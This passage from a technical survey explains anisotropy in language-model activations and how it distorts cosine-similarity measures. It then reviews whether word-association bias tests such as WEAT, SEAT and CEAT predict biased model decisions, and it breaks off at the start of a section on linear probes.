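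Some of the shared part comes from the first token of the text. Many language models produce very large activations at that position, whatever the token is, and many attention heads attend to it regardless of content. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a first vector much longer than the others must create one dominant direction, and finds this pattern in six models. This can ruin a similarity measurement that includes the first token. During the work for *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging the activations of all tokens in an input gave a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words until the first position was excluded.

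Anisotropy also has causes other than the first token. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports it in character-level language models, in transformers for other kinds of data and even in untrained layers. The paper links the effect to self-attention, where queries and keys drift along a shared direction during training, and this drift lets a head concentrate its attention on a few positions.

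Averaging over a text makes the shared part more dominant, because the parts specific to each token partly cancel while the shared part doesn't. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) derives the effect. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is roughly

1 / √( (1 + c/m)(1 + c/n) )

where c is the squared length of the token-specific part divided by that of the shared part. If c is 1, two single tokens score 0.5, two texts of 10 tokens score 0.91 and two texts of 100 tokens score 0.99. A researcher who compares long documents with short ones may therefore mistake length for similarity of content.

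### How much context changes a word

In 2019 Ethayarajh asked how far a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. The models were BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and ELMo, an older network that isn't a transformer. Ethayarajh collected words that occur in at least five different contexts and computed three measures at every layer:

- *Self-similarity* is the average cosine between a word's activations in different sentences. It is 1 if context has no effect.
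- *Intra-sentence similarity* is the average cosine between the activations in a sentence and their mean.
- *Maximum explainable variance* is the share of the variation in a word's activations that lies along the single best direction. Ethayarajh used it as an upper limit on how well one fixed vector could replace them all.

These measures mean little without a baseline. A self-similarity of 0.95 would suggest that context hardly matters if random words had a much lower average cosine similarity, but if theirs is 0.99, the same word in two sentences is less alike than two unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted from each measure the value for randomly chosen words at the same layer. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer.

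After this correction, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, as the vectors carried less information about the token and more about its context. The vectors for "the", "of" and "to" were among those that varied most across contexts, although these words don't have several distinct senses like "bank". This is evidence against the idea that a model picks one of a few stored senses for each word. In ELMo's upper layers, the vectors of words in the same sentence became more similar to each other. In BERT they became less similar but stayed more similar than those of random words, and in GPT-2 they were no more similar than those of random words.

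The best-known result is for the third measure. After the correction, one fixed vector explained on average no more than 5 percent of the variance in a word's activations in any layer of the three models. Ethayarajh concluded that static embeddings would be a poor replacement for contextual ones.

### One dimension out of 768

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) looked for the source of the high scores. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate each dimension's contribution to the average over 500,000 random token pairs. In two late layers of XLNet, a transformer from 2019, a single dimension out of 768 contributed more than 99 percent. In the last layer, that dimension has an average value of 180, while the others lie near zero. In word2vec and GloVe, no dimension contributed more than about 11 percent.

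Such a dimension might do no harm if it only added the same amount to every score, so Timkey and van Schijndel checked by deleting the top dimension and recomputing all the cosines. The new scores explained 99.8 percent of the variance in the old ones in word2vec, but less than 3 percent in XLNet's last layer, so a list of nearest neighbours there would have been almost completely different. Between one and five dimensions also largely determined the cosine in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. These dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, which have little to do with what most words mean.

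Centring doesn't always solve this. For example, the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) already have a mean of zero, so centring leaves them unchanged. The first two have a cosine of 0.98 because the first dimension varies ten times as much as the second. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation turns those two vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Centring followed by this division is called standardization.

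Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections by checking how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings for 4,577 word pairs. They represented each word by the average of its activations over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardization worked best overall. Centring alone helped in most cases but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary greatly from token to token. Removing the strongest few components or replacing each number with its rank also tended to help, but less reliably.

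Standardizing the vectors also overturned the conclusion that the last layers discard general word meaning in favor of the prediction task. Earlier researchers had inferred this because similarities between last-layer vectors matched human ratings poorly. After standardization, these similarities matched the ratings about as well as those from the middle layers did.

### Twenty-one models in ten languages

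Holmström and colleagues examined what anisotropy does to conclusions about newer models. Their question was how far a model uses the same representations for different languages. They ran 1,012 sentences, each in ten languages, through 21 base models of 125 million to 14 billion parameters and computed four published measures of sharing:

- *CKA* (centred kernel alignment) compares the overall pattern of similarities among sentences in one language with the pattern among their translations.
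- *ANC* (average neuron-wise correlation) checks whether each dimension rises and falls on the same sentences in both languages.
- *GMM dominance* keeps only the strongest components of the activations, fits a cloud of points for each language, and counts the tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.
- *ILO* (interlingual local overlap) finds the five nearest neighbours of each token's activation and checks how many other languages appear among them.

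If these measures capture something real, they should predict transfer, meaning how well a model that has been fine-tuned on a task in English does the same task in other languages. Holmström and colleagues tested this on five tasks. The results for five of the models show how the measures can disagree:

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Components holding 98% of variance | GMM dominance | ILO | Transfer score |
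|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 of 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 of 2,048 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 of 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 of 2,048 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 of 4,096 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

The components here are principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, ordered by variance. Holmström and colleagues computed them after centring, which removes the shift that the vectors share. In Qwen3-8B, two directions still hold 98 percent of the variance, and two was the smallest number the procedure allowed. The very large activations at the first token are a likely cause of this concentration. OPT-6.7B has the same average cosine, 0.99, but its variance is spread over thousands of directions, so models with the same average cosine can have very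 different geometries.

GMM dominance keeps only the components that account for 98 percent of the variance, which made its results badly misleading. Holmström and colleagues trained linear probes to name the language of a text. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, a probe given only the two strongest components did no better than chance, which is 10 percent for ten languages. A probe given only the discarded components was right at least 96 percent of the time. GMM dominance thus indicated heavy sharing between languages because it was computed in a plane that didn't contain their differences. In XGLM, which has no such plane, it indicated almost no sharing, although XGLM's transfer score was well above that of the mostly English OPT.

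ILO was the only measure whose relation to transfer held on all five tasks, after controlling for model size, and among models of the same family. Its rank correlation with the transfer score was 0.90, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order. ANC reached 0.84 but mainly separated one family from another. GMM dominance reached 0.52 and CKA 0.14.

ILO is a nearest-neighbour search with cosine similarity, one of the oldest word-vector tools, and it did better here than the more elaborate methods. ILO uses only the order of the scores, which stays the same if the same amount is added to every score. Centring the activations first changed a model's highest ILO by at most 0.010. When Holmström and colleagues used sentence averages instead of single tokens, centring changed it by up to 0.127, as one would expect if averaging strengthens the part the vectors share.

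The 21 models come from only five families, and both ILO and transfer depend on languages mixing locally. Holmström and colleagues recommend ILO as the measure that passed their checks, but they do not call it validated.

### Is anisotropy a defect?

Biś and colleagues argued in 2021 that most anisotropy comes from a shift shared by all the vectors, which centring removes. This seems right for many models and layers, but it doesn't cover the last layer of GPT-2 or the two dominant components of Qwen3-8B.

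Anisotropy is a problem for measuring similarity, but it does not make a model worse. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 have the most extreme geometry in the comparison and also the best transfer scores. Holmström and colleagues cite a study in which anisotropy had little effect on grouping texts by topic, and another in which making a model more anisotropic during fine-tuning improved its results.

Random pairs of vectors in static tables also have a positive average cosine, 0.13 in word2vec and 0.10 in GloVe. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the input tables of six language models and found averages from 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3 to 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M, the smallest of the six. The unembedding can have a shared direction too. In the model studied in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), the unembedding vectors have an average cosine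 of 0.518 with their own mean. Centring is therefore sensible for any of these tables, and static vectors and activations differ only in degree.

Some researchers correct the score instead of the vectors. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, take the average cosine μ of unrelated questions at each layer and rescale every score s to

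(s − μ) / (1 − μ)

An unrelated pair then scores about 0 and an identical pair scores 1. If μ is 0.99, a raw cosine of 0.995 becomes 0.5. The formula makes layers easier to compare, but it can't change which of two pairs scores higher, so it doesn't remove the influence of a dominant dimension. It also magnifies noise. At μ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the raw score becomes 0.1. Association tests also need a similar correction.

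A researcher cannot choose a correction from a single number. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) points out that IsoScore*, a more refined measure of anisotropy, gives the amount but not the directions responsible. Holmström and colleagues recommend publishing at least the average random cosine and the number of components alongside any similarity score.

### What stays static

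Nearest-neighbour search still works in the input table. Some of the clusters that Grindrod and Grindrod found in RoBERTa's table reflect quite abstract meanings. For example, one contains "split", "divided" and "separated". Spelling also affects the clusters. Colours and flavours are divided between two clusters, one with capitalized words such as "Blue" and "Chocolate" and one with lower-case words such as "purple" and "chocolate".

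Spelling matters even more for the closest neighbours. In the six tables that Shravan examined, the nearest neighbours of "run" are mostly variants of the same string, such as "Run", ".run" and "run" with a space in front. "Running" and "runner" are not among the top five. A modern tokenizer gives each spelling variant its own row, and the variants occur in similar contexts, so the model learns similar vectors for them. Anyone looking for related words has to filter out the variants first.

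A token's nearest neighbours are also more informative for some tokens than for others. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) estimated how many dimensions the region around each token fills. Tokens in lower-dimensional regions had coherent groups of neighbours, while neighbours in higher-dimensional regions sometimes shared only a first letter. The estimates were similar among models within the GPT-2 family and within the Llama 3 family.

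The layers soon rearrange these neighbourhoods. Shravan trained a model with 124 million parameters in which the neighbours of "nation" in the input table included "world", "population" and "regime". After two layers, they included "gamer", "fullback" and "Blackhawks". Shravan cautions that larger models may behave differently.

A second kind of static table can describe a deeper layer by averaging each vocabulary entry's activations at that layer over all its occurrences in a large collection of text. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, did this for the 1,000 most frequent tokens in five models. They also measured each head's average attention from one token to another, for example from "was" to "October". They then passed the input table's vectors through the layers without any text,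 using these fixed averages in place of real attention.

This simplified model predicted the true averages well. After centring, the cosine between the predicted and true averages stayed above 0.9 through GPT-2's middle layers and above 0.75 through most of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-14B, though two Llama models were exceptions. Replacing the averaged attention with counts of how often words occur near each other gave worse predictions. The average geometry therefore depends on the model's attention patterns as well as on word-pair statistics.

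Adler and colleagues tried the same substitution on real text, replacing every attention head with its average in three sizes of Pythia, a family of models with published training checkpoints. Surprisingly, early in training the models predicted text just as well with the substitution as without it. The substitution began to make predictions worse around when models learn to continue patterns from earlier in the same text.

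### Why the average and the 5 percent can both be right

A word's average activation is orderly even though one fixed vector explains less than 5 percent of the variance in the word's activations. These results are compatible because Adler and colleagues predicted the average itself, whereas Ethayarajh measured how the individual activations vary.

The 5 percent figure also seems to leave the average out. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean before it looks for directions, and Ethayarajh's numbers are hard to explain otherwise. In GPT-2's middle layers, random words have an average cosine of about 0.6. If their vectors have similar lengths, a single shared direction must account for about 60 percent of their squared length or more. A single word's activations should be at least as alike, yet the uncorrected figure for them is about 30 percent. (In BERT and ELMo even the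 uncorrected figure is below 5 percent.)

Suppose "bank" occurs in 50 sentences, and its activation in each is the word's average plus a deviation equal in length to the average. Suppose also that the deviations are perpendicular to the average and to each other. The average then accounts for about half of each activation's squared length, but once it is subtracted, the best single direction explains only about 2 percent of what remains. A word can therefore have a large and stable average even though every sentence changes its activation in a different way.

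Such summaries can be useful word vectors. When Ethayarajh reduced each word's activations in BERT's first layer to a single vector, the resulting vectors outperformed GloVe on seven of nine standard benchmarks. Vectors made the same way from GPT-2 did much worse. A single vector per word describes how a model typically represents the word, but not how the model handles it in an unusual sentence.

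### Geometry and use

Even a well-corrected similarity score doesn't show that the model uses the similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one dimension at a time to zero and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate the cosine barely changed the predictions. BERT showed a smaller mismatch between a dimension's effect on the cosine and its effect on the predictions. Directions that contribute little to the similarity may also matter to the model. In Qwen3-8B's middle layers, the directions that encode which language a text is in account for less than 2 percent of the variance, but the model presumably needs this information to reply in the right language.

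Geometric measurements also don't establish cause and effect. Every model in which Holmström and colleagues found heavy sharing by GMM dominance also had its variance concentrated in two components. This concentration might cause the model to process all languages in the same way, or it might be a side effect of something else. They suggest training models with an optimizer that suppresses anisotropy and checking whether the languages still share representations.

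## Correlation studies: do word-association scores predict what a model does?

An association test can score a model's vectors for bias in seconds. Testing a finished system for biased behaviour takes much longer, because each task needs its own labelled examples. The quick score can replace the slow test only if models with higher scores also show more bias in their behaviour. Researchers call measures taken on vectors intrinsic and measures of behaviour in a task extrinsic, and for years many assumed that the two rise and fall together.

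### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) from psychology measures how quickly people pair concepts. They pair flowers with pleasant words faster than with unpleasant ones, and insects the other way round. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned this into a test for word vectors, the WEAT, with cosine similarity in place of reaction time. It needs two equally large sets of target words, X and Y (flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant words). Each target word w gets a score:

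s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over b in B

The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = [ mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y ] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

Here is an invented example with two words in each set:

| | love | peace | ugly | rotten | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
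| tulip | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| moth | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| wasp | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The flowers average 0.2 and the insects −0.2, a difference of 0.4. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.224, so d is 0.4 / 0.224 = 1.79. The highest possible d is 2, which occurs when all the flowers share one score and all the insects share a lower one.

The test checks whether chance could explain the difference by reshuffling the target words into two new sets of equal size and counting how often the difference is larger. Two words per set allow only six splits, which is too few to rule out chance, while eight per set allow 12,870.

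In GloVe vectors, Caliskan and colleagues found that flowers were closer to pleasant words and insects to unpleasant ones, with an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in an IAT with 32 people. Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words (1.81), and European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41). They found every human bias they tested for, but they warn against comparing WEAT and IAT effect sizes directly, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, not people.

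Caliskan and colleagues also compared association scores with employment data. Across 50 occupations, the association of the occupation's name with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of workers in that occupation who were women in the United States in 2015. This is good evidence that word vectors reflect the society that produced the text, but it doesn't show what a program does with the vectors. They raised the possibility of prejudiced résumé screening, but didn't test a screening program.

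If we divide every cosine in the example by 100, or add 0.5 to each, the effect size d is still 1.79. The WEAT therefore still returns a normal-looking effect size in a transformer layer where all cosines lie between 0.98 and 1, even if the tiny differences between them are mostly noise. Rescaling the cosines to correct for anisotropy doesn't change d either, so a correction has to be applied to the vectors themselves to affect it.

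A single effect size d also doesn't show which target set a difference comes from. Adding 0.2 to every s in the example makes the flowers very pleasant and the insects neutral on average, while subtracting 0.2 makes the flowers neutral and the insects very unpleasant, but d stays the same. *ML-EAT* (2024) therefore adds a separate effect size for each target set, along with the mean and standard deviation of each of the four underlying sets of cosines. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

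### Template sentences

A name has no single vector in a transformer, so the tester has to supply a sentence. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), May, Wang and colleagues used short templates that add as little meaning as possible, such as "This is Katie" and "Adam is there". Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) applies the WEAT formula to one vector per sentence. They tried it on seven models, from plain averages of GloVe vectors to ELMo, GPT and BERT. There is no standard way to get one vector from a sentence, so they used the activation at the marker that opens the text for BERT, the activation at the last token for GPT, and an average over the tokens, summed over the layers, for ELMo.

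Older sentence models showed most of the biases that Caliskan and colleagues had found, and BERT showed few. May and colleagues did not conclude that BERT was less biased because, in their view, WEAT and SEAT can detect a bias but can't show that there is none.

Two other results added to their doubts. One test measures whether a model associates men more with mathematics and women more with the arts, and another uses science instead of mathematics. The two tests should give similar results, and with averaged GloVe vectors they did. In BERT, GPT and a third model, the two tests gave very different results. In GPT, for example, the mathematics test had a p-value of 0.89, which is no sign of an association. An even stranger result came from three versions of the test on African American and European American names, which use smaller and smaller word lists. Smaller lists should weaken the statistical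 evidence, but in ELMo the evidence grew stronger.

May and colleagues concluded that a list such as the pleasant words doesn't form one coherent concept in these models, although the test assumes it does. They suggested two possible reasons: the templates may be less neutral than they look, and cosine similarity may be the wrong measure for such vectors. Later work found that a few dimensions can determine the cosine similarity in BERT and GPT-2, which makes the second reason more plausible but doesn't rule out the first.

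### Ten thousand samples of real sentences

*Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020) replaced the templates with sentences people had written, taken from 500 million Reddit comments. The new difficulty is that the effect size depends on which sentences are chosen. If a test has 20 words and each occurs in only two sentences, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible results.

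Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) draws 10,000 samples from these possibilities. For each sample it picks one sentence per word at random and computes the effect size d_i from the activations. It then pools the samples with a random-effects model, a method for combining medical or psychological studies whose true effects may differ:

pooled d = Σ v_i d_i / Σ v_i, where v_i = 1 / (V_i + σ²)

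V_i is the variance within a sample, and σ² is the variance between samples. A noisy sample gets less weight, but when contexts differ a lot, σ² is much larger than V_i and all samples get almost equal weight.

ELMo had the highest scores overall, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. Guo and Caliskan suggest that the more a word's vector depends on its context, the less it can encode general stereotypes. Their harmless control tests suggest another explanation, that the measure works poorly on GPT-2. For flowers and insects, the pooled effect was 1.40 in ELMo but only 0.14 in GPT-2. For musical instruments and weapons, it was 1.56 in ELMo and −0.27 in GPT-2, which would mean that GPT-2 represents weapons as more pleasant than instruments. The GPT-2 scores come from its last layer, where even random words have an average cosine close to 1. Since the measure barely detects the pleasantness of flowers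 there, a low score is poor evidence that GPT-2 lacks racial or gender bias.

The p-values don't help distinguish these explanations. Almost all are below 10⁻³⁰, including the one for weapons in GPT-2. With 10,000 samples, a number the researcher chooses, even a small average differs reliably from zero.

### Predictions in place of cosines

A language model also produces something that a table of word vectors doesn't, namely probabilities for words in a sentence. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, used these instead of cosines. BERT learned by filling in blanks, so they gave it "___ is a programmer" and recorded the probability of "he". They then blanked out "programmer" as well and recorded the probability of "he" again. The association is

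log [ P(he | "___ is a programmer") / P(he | "___ is a ___") ]

The formula divides by the second probability because BERT may prefer "he" in any sentence of this form. The bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she". Suppose the probability of "he" rises from 0.4 to 0.6 when "programmer" appears, and that of "she" falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The associations are log 1.5 = 0.41 and log 0.5 = −0.69, so the bias score is 1.10. The formula has the same form as the PMI behind word2vec, with a sentence in place of a window of neighbouring words.

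The results for two of the original tests show how much depends on the method (the two teams that tested BERT used slightly different versions of it):

| Method | Model | Surrounding text | Flowers and insects | Career and family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | GloVe | none | 1.50 | 1.81 |
| WEAT | BERT, last layer | templates | 0.67, not significant | 0.50, not significant |
| CEAT | BERT, last layer | random Reddit sentences | 0.97 | 0.92 |
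| CEAT | BERT, last layer | one set of Reddit sentences, also used for other models | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Prediction score | BERT | templates | 0.87 | 1.13 |

Choosing different Reddit sentences cut BERT's career score by more than half. Using templates, Kurita and colleagues found significant bias in all five tests when they scored predictions, but in none when they scored cosines. Part of this difference may come from the word lists, because the researchers replaced rare names with common words such as "he", "she" and "flower" for the prediction score but kept the original lists for the cosine score. BERT's vocabulary contained only five of the African American names.

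The prediction score also has a weakness. By this score, BERT linked 80 percent of positive character traits and 79 percent of negative ones more strongly to "he" than to "she". This looks more like a general preference for "he" than a stereotype about character, and the division should have removed such a preference.

Unlike the other designers of such tests, Kurita and colleagues compared their score with behaviour. They built a system on BERT that decides which of two people in a text a pronoun refers to, or that it refers to neither. It chose "neither" more often for female pronouns (13.9 percent on average) than for male ones (11.5 percent), although the training data leaned slightly the other way. It also did so more often in texts on topics that their score linked to men. The rank correlation was 0.207, clearly more than chance but much too weak to predict the system's choice in a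 given text.

### Hundreds of models trained to find out

Caliskan and colleagues designed the WEAT to show that ordinary text carries human biases. Other researchers then used it to predict how a system would treat people. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) call this shift "a somewhat muddy logical journey" in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT, and knew of no work confirming that the scores were linked to a system's behaviour.

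To test this, they needed many versions of the same vectors with different amounts of bias. They started from word2vec and fastText, a similar program that builds a word's vector partly from pieces of its spelling, and changed the bias in two ways. They edited the training text, since deleting some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" lowers the bias and deleting some like "He was a talented housekeeper" raises it. They also moved the finished vectors, for example by pushing "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". For each version, they computed the WEAT score, trained a complete system on the vectors, and measured how much its performance differed between groups.

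The systems covered two kinds of task, coreference resolution and hate speech detection. In coreference resolution, a system must decide whether "she" in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming" means the nurse or the farmer. A biased system makes more mistakes when the right answer goes against a stereotype. In hate speech detection, a biased system misses more abuse of one group than of others, or raises more false alarms for that group.

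Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that the correlation between WEAT scores and model behavior varied with the task, language and embedding program, whereas a good predictor would show a clear positive correlation in every combination. For coreference, they found a moderate positive correlation with word2vec and none with fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT scores correlated positively with the gap in detected abuse when they had adjusted the trained vectors, and negatively when they had edited the training text. For gender bias in Spanish, no condition showed a positive correlation.

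The Spanish test also needed new word lists. In a literal translation of the English lists, almost all the nouns for both science and art are grammatically feminine. Since words of the same grammatical gender lie closer together, the test would have measured grammar as well as bias.

These were static vectors, which don't require the choices of template, layer and context that complicated SEAT and CEAT. WEAT still predicted behaviour badly, so the move to transformers can't be the whole reason association scores fail. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected the problem to be worse in larger models. In fastText, changing one word's vector also changes the vectors of words that share parts of its spelling, and language models also build words from pieces.

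### The same bias on both sides

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that word-association scores and tests of model behavior had usually measured different biases. One WEAT test measures whether men are associated with mathematics and women with the arts, while the coreference test WinoBias covers occupations such as physician and secretary. There is little reason to expect a score for school subjects to predict mistakes about jobs.

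They repeated the experiment with 45 versions of the vectors, and this time took the words for the WEAT from the behavioural test itself. For coreference they used the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias together with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech they extracted the words most typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about or by each group. The rank correlations changed completely for one task and hardly at all for the other:

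| Behaviour | WEAT with the original lists | WEAT with matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias in coreference | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Gender and racial bias in hate speech detection | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

Another intrinsic measure, which trains a small classifier on the attribute words, reached 0.56 to 0.67 for coreference with matched lists.

The high figures need some caution because Katô and Miyao had also used an expanded version of the matched lists to make the vectors more or less biased. They moved the job words towards or away from the pronouns, then checked whether the WEAT and the coreference system responded to those same words. Both did, which shows that the system uses the associations, but not that the WEAT could rank vectors whose bias differs for other reasons, such as a different training text. Even vectors with a WEAT score of 0 left a gap of about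 0.1 in the coreference system's accuracy score (F1), so a perfect WEAT score wouldn't have meant that the system was fair.

Katô and Miyao suspect that the two tasks differ in how directly they depend on single words. A coreference system links a job to a pronoun, and the WEAT measures almost exactly that link. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole sentence, since people also use hateful words when they quote or criticize someone. They couldn't confirm this explanation, but if it is right, association scores should be least useful for the long texts and complicated judgements that people now give to large language models.

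### Surnames and decisions in 2026

Many current models give outsiders no access to their activations, so researchers have to ask the models for associations in words. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) studies Chilean surnames this way, some of which are strongly linked to the upper class. It covers eight models and 8,256 responses. In one part, each model divided 100 points among possible backgrounds for a person with a given surname, such as more and less prestigious universities. In another, the model scored invented candidates for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared several times with only the name changed.

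The table gives the difference between elite and common surnames on both measures:

| Model | Points for high status | Score as a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.05 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −1.37 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.15 |
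| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | −1.27 |

Elite surnames are often unusual, so Abdullah X also tested rare surnames without a link to high status. All eight models scored the elite surnames higher than these, which rules out rarity as the explanation. But the associations hardly affected the decisions. For five models, the study showed that the effect was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to establish this, and the effect for Llama 4 Maverick was small but close to that limit.

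Across the eight models, the correlation between the two columns is 0.20. This is nearly uninformative with so few models, because the usual 95 percent interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, and leaving out GPT-5.4 Nano makes the correlation slightly negative. Most of the decision effects are also so close to zero that the associations have little to predict. The individual rows are stronger evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash associated elite surnames with high status more strongly than any other model but treated the candidates the same, so a strong association doesn't have to lead to a biased decision.

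The study's association score comes from a question that forces the model to guess, not from measurements of its vectors. When the models were free to decline, four of them always did. The results therefore don't show whether a WEAT on activations would have predicted the decisions. Abdullah X also skipped the planned checks with repeated runs and English prompts because the budget had run out. Names do matter in some settings, as in earlier audits cited by the paper, where changing an applicant's name altered hiring and salary recommendations for identical qualifications.

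### Correlation across what?

In contrast, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found correlations of at least 0.94 between a model's intrinsic bias and its bias when answering a prompt. Their Apple study, *Bias after Prompting*, tested versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral on WinoBias. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model picked that occupation for "he" than for "she". The intrinsic measure compares the probabilities of possible continuations of a sentence, and the prompted measure uses a multiple-choice question.

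This avoids the mismatch that Katô and Miyao criticized, but it makes a high correlation easier to get. Both measures use the same sentences and the same formula, and both record which answer the model favours, so neither measures vectors. On a different benchmark, the correlations were just as high for age and economic status, but were as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

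The correlation here is also across occupations within one model, whereas the surname study compared different models. The two kinds of comparison can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that model P has intrinsic biases of 10, 20 and 30 for three occupations and prompted biases of 1, 2 and 3, and that model Q has 5, 10 and 15 on both measures. The correlation within each model is 1, but P has twice Q's intrinsic bias and a fifth of Q's prompted bias. Someone who chose the model with the lower intrinsic scores would therefore choose Q, which has more prompted bias.

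Sivakumar and colleagues saw something similar in the Apple study. When they asked Llama 3 8B a direct question, its average bias fell from 28 to 7 percent on sentences where grammar settles who the pronoun means, but rose slightly, from 46 to 49 percent, on ambiguous sentences. The intrinsic measure showed which occupations the model would treat unequally, though not by how much, so it can still help someone decide which occupations to test first.

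Even a high correlation can't show that the associations cause the behaviour. Both may come from the same training text, so removing the associations might not change the decisions. Sivakumar and colleagues say that they make no causal claim.

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, changed the associations themselves in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to give "women" and "men" nearly equal probability as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between the stereotypical answer and its opposite fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then fine-tuned the models to make predictions about people's income, employment and credit, and compared the results for men and women with those of models that hadn't had the earlier training.

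The differences between men and women shrank in 23 of 27 comparisons, but mostly by small amounts. On the income task, the gap in error rates, a standard measure of unfairness, fell from 0.300 to 0.280 in Llama. Removing about 90 percent of the measured association therefore reduced unfairness by only about 7 percent. Most of the remaining unfairness probably comes from the income data used for fine-tuning. On the credit data, the smallest of the three sets, Llama's gap widened from 0.130 to 0.240.

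This is better evidence of a causal link than any correlation, and it suggests that the link is real but weak. It still doesn't identify the cause exactly, because Arzaghi and colleagues retrained the whole model, which may have changed much besides its associations with men and women.

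## Controlled experiments: detecting and removing a concept

A controlled experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, unlike retraining a whole model. A researcher can test whether a classifier detects a concept in a set of vectors more easily than it detects something meaningless, or delete the concept from the vectors and see how the output changes. Researchers first deleted concepts from static word vectors and now delete them from the activations of large language models.

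### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a classifier with a single layer. To read a word's part of speech off its activation h, it computes

p(tag | h) = softmax(W h + b)

W has one row per tag, so each tag's score is the dot product of the activation with that tag's row, plus a constant from b. The researcher collects activations for words whose tags are known, adjusts W and b (but not the language model) until the probe predicts these tags well, and then measures its accuracy on new sentences.

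High accuracy can mean that the activations represent parts of speech, or that the probe has learned the task from other information. With 45 tags and activations of 1,000 numbers, W and b together hold 45,045 adjustable numbers, which leaves a lot of room for memorizing. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it recognizes the vector for "walk". Such a probe would also answer "verb" for "a long walk", where the word is a noun.

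With a static table, a researcher can prevent a probe from doing well just by recognizing words if the probe is trained on some words and tested on others. This is harder with activations because a word like "walk" has a slightly different vector in every sentence. The word can appear in both the training and test data without any vector being repeated, and a probe that recognizes it will still do well.

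### Random labels as a control

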